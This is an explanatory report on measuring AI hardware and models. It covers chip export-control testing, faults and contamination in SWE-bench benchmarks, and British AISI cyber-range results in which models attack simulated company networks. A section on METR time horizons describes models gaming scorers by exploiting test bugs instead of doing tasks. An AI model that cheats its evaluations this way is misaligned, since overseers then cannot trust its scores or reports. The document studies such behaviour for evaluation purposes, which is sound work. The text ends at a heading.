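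The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to be able to confirm a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in its package. Interconnect bandwidth is the combined data rate of all the chip's external connections, which for the H200 is a little over 1,000 GB/s on Nvidia's figures. The H200 has 141 GB of memory in its package. The rule sets no fixed limit on interconnect bandwidth or the amount of memory, but neither may exceed the value in the licence application. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power consumption and explain any change to its specifications since launch.

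A factory test checks that a chip is fast enough for its buyer. The export check instead requires the chip to perform "at or below" its declared level, so a chip that runs faster than declared fails, even though one too slow to satisfy its buyer would pass.

The laboratory's job is difficult because TPP is a theoretical maximum and real programs run below it. A chip that reaches 18,000 in a speed test might have a peak of 20,000 or 22,000. The test gives only a lower bound on the peak, much as a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. To find the peak, the laboratory has to determine how many processing units are active, what each can do per clock cycle and how fast the clock can run. A speed test alone would be unlikely to show whether the MI325X is under the limit, because its margin is only 0.4%. The rule doesn't specify a test method or a permitted measurement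 error.

If everything matches, the laboratory issues a certificate, which the exporter must submit to BIS before the chips leave the country. The rule does not require anyone to publish the certificate. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS of a qualified replacement.

### What a sample can show

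BIS allows the laboratory to pick and test a representative sample from each batch, and sets no sample size. Suppose the laboratory tests 60 chips from a shipment of 10,000 and all of them conform. The 3/n rule then gives 95% confidence that no more than about 3/60, or 5%, of the shipment fails to conform, which could still be 500 chips. The limit is tighter for a small shipment. If 60 chips from a shipment of 100 are tested and all conform, the laboratory can rule out four or more bad chips with the same confidence.

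The calculation assumes that the laboratory picks chips at random from the whole shipment. Faster chips slipped into the shipment would probably be together in a few crates, and a laboratory that opened only other crates would miss all of them. The rule also does not require the laboratory to seal the crates after testing, so the certificate's reliability depends on how securely the chips are kept between the test and the flight.

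I expect none of this to matter much in practice for the H200, because of the chip itself rather than the sampling.

Even if Nvidia switched on all 144 of the H200's processing blocks instead of the usual 132, the chip's TPP at the same clock speed would be about 17,300, so manufacturing variation cannot put an H200 over the limit. Someone would have to pass off a different product as an H200, and the amount of memory alone would usually reveal the substitution.

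### Peak speed and useful speed

A chip with a higher TPP does not always get more work done. Meta reported that the Nvidia H100 GPUs it used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, up to 16,000 at a time, ran at 38% to 43% of their peak speed. The rest was lost to waiting for data and other overheads.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures the speed that AI systems reach in practice. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. One early test ended when an image classifier labelled 75.9% of the test pictures correctly, so a company could not win with shortcuts that left the classifier less accurate. Entrants in the closed division all train the same model in essentially the same way, which makes their systems comparable, while those in the open division may change the model or the method. For chips that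 run finished models, MLPerf measures how much output a system produces while keeping response times within set limits.

The entries are whole systems, including networks and software. In the November 2025 results, Nvidia used more than 5,000 of its Blackwell GPUs to train a model with 405 billion weights to the target in ten minutes. Earlier that year, AMD entered the MI325X in a test that adapts an existing language model to a new task. The MI325X was roughly as fast as the H200, although its TPP is 32% higher. AMD claimed a speed lead of up to 8%.

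Memory explains much of the difference between chips when they serve models. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, a chip has to read all the weights of an ordinary language model. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H200 can read 4,800 GB per second, or all the weights about 69 times, so a single user can get at most about 69 tokens per second. Each token also takes two arithmetic operations per weight, and at peak speed the chip could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens per second. Serving software narrows this gap by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at around 200 simultaneous users. Below that, a chip with the same TPP and half the memory bandwidth would be about half as fast.

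The amount of memory also matters. At two bytes per weight, the same model needs 140 GB, which nearly fills an H200. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* lists the MI325X with 256 GB, which leaves plenty of room.

Training processes large batches of text and reuses each weight many times, so TPP is a better guide for training. But the GPUs also have to exchange gradients. Moving 90 GB takes at least 0.1 seconds over connections of 900 GB/s and more than twice as long at 400 GB/s. Unless the software can overlap the exchange with other work, the GPUs sit idle until it finishes.

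Peak speed has a strong advantage over delivered speed as the basis for an upper limit on exports. Delivered speed improves whenever somebody writes better software, so a chip could cross the limit after its export without any physical change. An exporter who wanted a low score could also tune the software badly. US regulators did once move partway toward delivered speed. Their 2006 formula for computers multiplied peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, to reflect how much of the peak each type reached in practice.

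### What happens after the test

The laboratory examines the chips before they leave the United States. BIS relies on documents from the exporter and the buyer for everything that happens afterward, and it says it will routinely check those documents.

An investigation by *The New York Times* shows how weak such documents can be, a problem that measuring TPP accurately does not solve. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, reporters visited the addresses of two approved buyers, New Matrix and Maginfra, and found empty offices. People linked to New Matrix also had ties to companies under US sanctions. Both firms were supposed to build the chips into servers for somebody else, but it was unclear for whom.

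The four quantities also would not help BIS find a chip that had moved to another building. Remote use is even harder to observe because the chip stays where it is. The rule forbids buyers who rent out computing power from passing models trained on the chips to undisclosed customers without permission, but no hardware test can enforce that.

The laboratory also measures a chip as it is configured on the day of the test. A manufacturer can limit a chip permanently by blowing fuses, or it can set the limit in firmware, the built-in software that controls settings such as clock speed, which can be easier to change. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on its cryptocurrency mining speed, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on some systems. If firmware kept a chip's TPP low, the chip could pass every test and become faster after delivery. This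 risk is minor for the H200, which Nvidia sells in the same form in the US, but serious for any chip that a maker has slowed down for export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as verifying "performance and security". But the rule does not specify a security test, and measuring the four quantities would not reveal a circuit hidden in the chip, for example.

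### Numerical limits and the chips designed to fit them

The argument for a numerical limit is that everyone can tell in advance whether a product exceeds it. The law firm Baker McKenzie says TPP rests on "clear, objective criteria". A designer can calculate it before building the chip, and officials don't have to guess how the chip might be used. Similar products also get the same result, which is less certain when officials judge each one by its likely uses.

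A designer who knows the limits can design a chip to fall just below them. The 2022 controls applied to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the computing power of an existing chip but cut its interconnect bandwidth to 400 GB/s. In 2023 BIS removed interconnect bandwidth as a criterion (National Law Review, 2023) and introduced TPP. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

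The H20 also shows that limiting one quantity can leave others unrestricted. It has 15% of the H100's TPP but a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with the H100's 3,350. It can therefore generate text for a single user faster than the H100, even though it was meant to be a weak substitute. The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025. That November it refused to allow the B30A, another reduced chip for China, and Nvidia was reworking the design in the hope of approval, according to a report carried by Business Recorder (2025).

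Measures also go out of date. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that an older formula had overrated computers that worked with short numbers, so regulators decided to count only 64-bit arithmetic. Twenty years later, AI chips are built to work with short numbers. The H200 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, under 4% of its 8-bit speed without the sparsity shortcut.

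The January rule makes it harder than earlier rules did to design a chip that falls just under the limits. It adds a limit on memory bandwidth, which would catch a chip with modest computing power and very fast memory. More importantly, it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and it caps exports at half of American sales, so a chip made only for China could not be exported under it. However, the limits are based on the products available at one time, and BIS will have to revise them if it wants the category to keep up with the market.

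### Shipments and rules in late 2026

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Larger deliveries had to wait for permission from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. The first of these arrived in August, but each buyer had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

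Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that this figure covers the whole Hopper generation of chips, not only the H200. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

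The main obstacle to these exports in 2026 was Chinese policy. The performance limits and testing laboratories don't seem to have delayed many chips. But because of the testing requirement, H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to enter the United States before they can go to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on entry.

BIS has also turned to how chips are used after delivery. A rule published on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s or 573 MI325Xs. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting chips between buildings. The requirement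 can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre starts using them for such customers.

Here the rule controls how much computing power a customer can reach, and it relies on a data centre's records of who its customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

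## SWE-bench Verified: how a standard benchmark measures a model and wears out

A chip's TPP can be calculated from its design, but no formula gives a language model's ability to write software. Developers instead estimate it with a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded tasks. From 2024 until early 2026, the standard programming benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 problems from real software projects.

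### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

Open-source projects publish their code, often on the website GitHub, alongside a list of bug reports and requests called issues. Someone who fixes an issue submits the change as a pull request, usually with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works as it should. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from resolved issues in 12 projects written in Python.

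The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, then edits the code. The testing software applies these edits as a patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

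This works well when the hidden tests check what the issue describes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a function in a mathematics library that crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The issue shows the crash, and the hidden test checks that the function now handles that input. In another task, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The project's programmers had decided to retire the setting, so the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose in a discussion the model cannot see. If the model makes the setting work instead, it fails the test.

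### Choosing the 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which models need stronger safeguards. A model's ability to do software engineering on its own was part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. Impossible tasks in the benchmark would make models look less capable than they were, which could lead OpenAI to underestimate the risk.

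OpenAI and the SWE-bench researchers had 93 Python programmers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three programmers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how unfair the tests were. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, most often because the tests might reject a correct solution. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many hard tasks as it could and picked the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, the programmers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

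GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored at best 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the programmers had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%. In September, *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The first and third models differ by four tasks out of 500. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated, meaning the leading models all score so high that the differences between them mean little.

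### The audit of February 2026

Before that last jump, progress had slowed, with the top score rising only six points in six months. OpenAI suspected that faults in the tasks were partly responsible. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

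In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One test requires a function named get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions, so a working patch with any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One pull request had fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

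The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because the engineers did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier called the error rate "relatively low". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites its own estimate of 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks.

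Later scores suggest that OpenAI's engineers were too pessimistic about what a model could pass. They described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the style of the surrounding code or recalled them from training.

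### Tasks that models had already seen

Contamination means that test material has got into a model's training data. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench Verified because the projects, issues and fixes are all public. OpenAI noticed it when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the Django project, the hidden tests required a setting named edit_only, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

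OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what other models had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to prompt another model for details. A further model assessed how much new information about the task each answer contained. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced material from some tasks. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini produced the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only a task's identifier.

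OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, but in OpenAI's own transcript, the model put the two correct new lines before an existing step that they should follow. More importantly, OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. It says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures. The audit therefore shows contamination in models from three companies, but not how many points it adds to any model's score.

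OpenAI alone counted the 82 faulty tasks and questioned the three models, but anyone can check the examples because the tasks and tests are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. But OpenAI helped create the benchmark, and some of its evidence is against its own model.

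### How broken tasks change scores and rankings

Let f be the share of tasks that are broken, s the share of sound tasks a model solves, and g the share of broken tasks it passes anyway. Then

score = (1 − f)s + fg.

With 82 broken tasks out of 500, f is 0.164. Suppose model A solves 95% of the 418 sound tasks and model B solves 88%. If neither passes any broken task, A scores 79.4% and B 73.6%. The benchmark still ranks A above B, but the gap shrinks from seven points to just under six.

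Now suppose that B remembers what the tests require in half of the broken tasks. It gains 41 passes, for a total of 409 out of 500, or 81.8%. The weaker programmer now ranks first. In general, B overtakes A when

f(g_B − g_A) > (1 − f)(s_A − s_B).

If 16.4% of tasks are broken (f = 0.164), a model that has memorized the solutions to all of them can match the overall score of a model that has memorized none, even if it scores up to 19.6 percentage points lower on the sound tasks. Contamination can therefore reverse a ranking, which broken tasks cannot do if every model fails them equally. Memorization gives a larger advantage on broken tasks that are harder to solve honestly.

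### The replacement had similar faults

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from code under licences such as the GPL, which Scale hoped would deter companies from training on it. Another 276 come from the unpublished code of 18 start-ups, and Scale holds back the remaining 858.

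In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of all public tasks. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the real share could be higher.

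Many of the faults were familiar, such as vague or misleading descriptions and overly strict tests, which lower scores. Other tests checked too little, which raises scores because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, but the top score OpenAI cites is 80.3%, so at least about 75 of the broken tasks must have been possible to pass.

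The 30% is OpenAI's estimate, but it has some outside support. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the project histories stored with the tasks. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by the coding-tool vendor Morph, says Scale released a validated set of 642 public tasks in September.

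### One model, two harnesses

OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise came from changes in testing rather than better models. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score in Scale's first runs, and the same model scored 41.8% on Scale's later leaderboard. The difference must come from the settings or the harness, which is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, time limits and scoring. Scale Labs notes that some entries on its leaderboard were limited to 50 turns per task and others to 250.

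ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, provides a cleaner comparison. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. Between steps, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

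| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The better runs also cost less, with the 99.9% score costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% score about $26,000.

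Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation also helped the older model.

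The Standard harness score is better for comparing developers, because each model gets the same help. The higher score matters more for a safety decision, because customers and attackers can use the better harness too. A tester who had seen only the 62.7% score would have badly underestimated what Astra could do in these games.

### What the scores are supposed to measure

Even with the tests and the harness fixed, construct validity remains a problem. SWE-bench Verified uses real tasks, which is a strength, but passing the tests is only part of a programmer's job. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. The patches came from AI systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR corrected for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental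 limit on the systems' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by researchers at Oxford, looked for such gaps across the field. It started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and what its authors claimed.

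Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The choice of tasks can make a score misleading. In one of the review's examples, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model may do well on them and still fail with larger numbers. A developer who read the score as "mathematical ability" could wrongly expect the model to handle the numbers in an ordinary spreadsheet.

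When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covered only conference papers, so it would have missed benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Whether flawed benchmarks still rank models

Despite these problems, benchmark scores may still put models in roughly the right order. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* offers some evidence for this, based on the results of 134 AI systems on all 500 tasks, including the broken ones. The researchers gave each system one number for ability and each task one for difficulty, fitted these numbers to 80% of the results, and predicted the rest. When a success and a failure were picked at random, the predictions rated the success as more likely 94% of the time.

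So the results are orderly, but part of that accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and in this method a broken task looks like a very hard one. The result also doesn't show what the ability number measures. If stronger systems also remember more of the public fixes, the number would reflect both memory and skill.

Combined indices are meant to reduce dependence on any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale using their scores on many benchmarks. It applies the S-shaped curve used in testing to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other benchmarks link them. A saturated benchmark has little influence on the ranking of the best models because the curve is nearly flat at the top.

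Faults specific to one benchmark partly cancel out in such an index. The index is still biased toward a company's models if their training data contains many public benchmarks, or if they are regularly tested with a better harness than other models.

The defender seems to be right about large differences. On Scale's start-up code, GPT-4o scored 3.6% and the best model 51.5%, according to the copy of the leaderboard that Morph published. Contaminated tasks cannot explain that gap, because the code is not on the public internet. The ranking is much less certain when differences are small. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by seven points on the public tasks but trails it by four on the private ones, where each model's margin of error is about six points.

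### What a score can add to a release decision

OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Overly strict tests and a weak harness make a model look less capable than it is, so it might score below a threshold it has reached. Contamination and weak tests make it look more capable than it is, which can lead to unnecessary restrictions. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release widely, and a high score is a reason to test further.

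A saturated benchmark also can't show whether a model has reached a threshold set above the benchmark's hardest tasks. More than 90% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified take an experienced engineer an hour or less, so even a score of 97% doesn't show whether a model could complete a month-long project unaided.

Benchmarks are more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model in an unchanged harness. They are cheap enough to run repeatedly during training, and the developer can use a sudden rise in scores as a signal to start slower and more expensive tests. For those tests, OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, as in its GDPval benchmark. This reduces contamination and reliance on rigid automatic tests, but it takes much more work, and outsiders cannot inspect tasks that remain secret.

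## Cyber and autonomy tests by government institutes and outside evaluators

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result. Governments and non-profits now run their own tests, which mostly measure whether a model can break into computer networks and how much work it can do without human help. Many of the published results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023.

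### An attack in 32 steps

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Each challenge tests one skill. Real attackers have to link many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, represents the network of a small company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In each run, the model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, and can use up to 100 million tokens. A run counts as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps, but AISI also records how far incomplete runs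 got.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI originally reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

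When a test requires a long chain of steps, small differences in skill produce large differences in the score. If a model had the same independent probability q of succeeding at each step, it would complete all 32 steps of the range with probability q³². A completion rate of 30% requires q to be 96.3%, and a rate of 60% requires 98.4%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a model could similarly double its score by making roughly half as many mistakes.

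The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is given access.

### What ten runs can show

The 3/n rule for clean records doesn't apply when a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A Wilson interval does. It contains every true success rate p that would make the observed rate p̂ unsurprising, meaning that the two differ by at most z standard errors:

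|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Model on The Last Ones | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

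The scores on The Last Ones are, by themselves, weak evidence that the later Mythos checkpoint is better than the first. If both had the same success rate, chance alone would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may still be better, since it completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, and the first checkpoint never did.

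The results are much stronger evidence that both checkpoints can complete the attack than that one is better, because three successes are enough to show that a checkpoint can do it. Even if the first checkpoint's true success rate were 11%, the bottom of its interval, it would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For a safety decision, whether a checkpoint can complete the attack matters more than which checkpoint is better, since an attacker can try again.

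The intervals cover only the variation between runs on one network with one token budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget would probably raise its success rate. Ten runs on one network are also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people doubted Mythos was exceptional, arguing that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results for the first checkpoint are consistent with their argument. GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

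### A harder network with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, including signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range's designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

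A model succeeded if it obtained the encoded password of the administrator of the company's research network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Wilson interval 76–100%). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished (74–100%), and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, and was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in their 15 combined runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

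AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it should have been. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network for intruders. AISI plans to fix the router and test starting points outside and inside the network.

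Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both points seem right, because some companies have security staff who would notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, while many have older systems and weaker controls.

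In September, Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber abilities, had reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used different targets, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a model that typically needs 42.6 hours to succeed will look incapable if a tester stops it after ten. Irregular also tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection, which Zero Energy does not measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the large improvement in breaking into networks may not have extended to evasion.

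### Time horizons and the scoring of cheating

METR puts tasks of different lengths on one scale. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, σ is the S-shaped curve from before, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

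AISI calculates similar horizons for hacking tasks but requires 80% reliability, which makes them shorter. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests, which allowed at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

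The method works badly once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, because there are then few failures to show where its success rate begins to fall. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The results can show that both models have long horizons, but not how long those horizons are.

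Cheating is a further problem. A model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts many 16-hour tasks, completes 60% of them honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.6, the horizons are about 26, 57 and 79 hours. The way the tester counts a fifth of the attempts can therefore change the result threefold, because the curve extrapolates well beyond the length of the tasks attempted.

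The best of the three methods depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants finished work should count cheating as failure. A safety tester wants to know what the model could do if it tried, and an attempt that ended in cheating may not show that. Leaving these attempts out seems reasonable, but if the model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot do, the result will be too high. It makes sense to publish all three values along with the rate of cheating, since the model's tendency to cheat is also worth knowing.

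### Attacks that nobody requested

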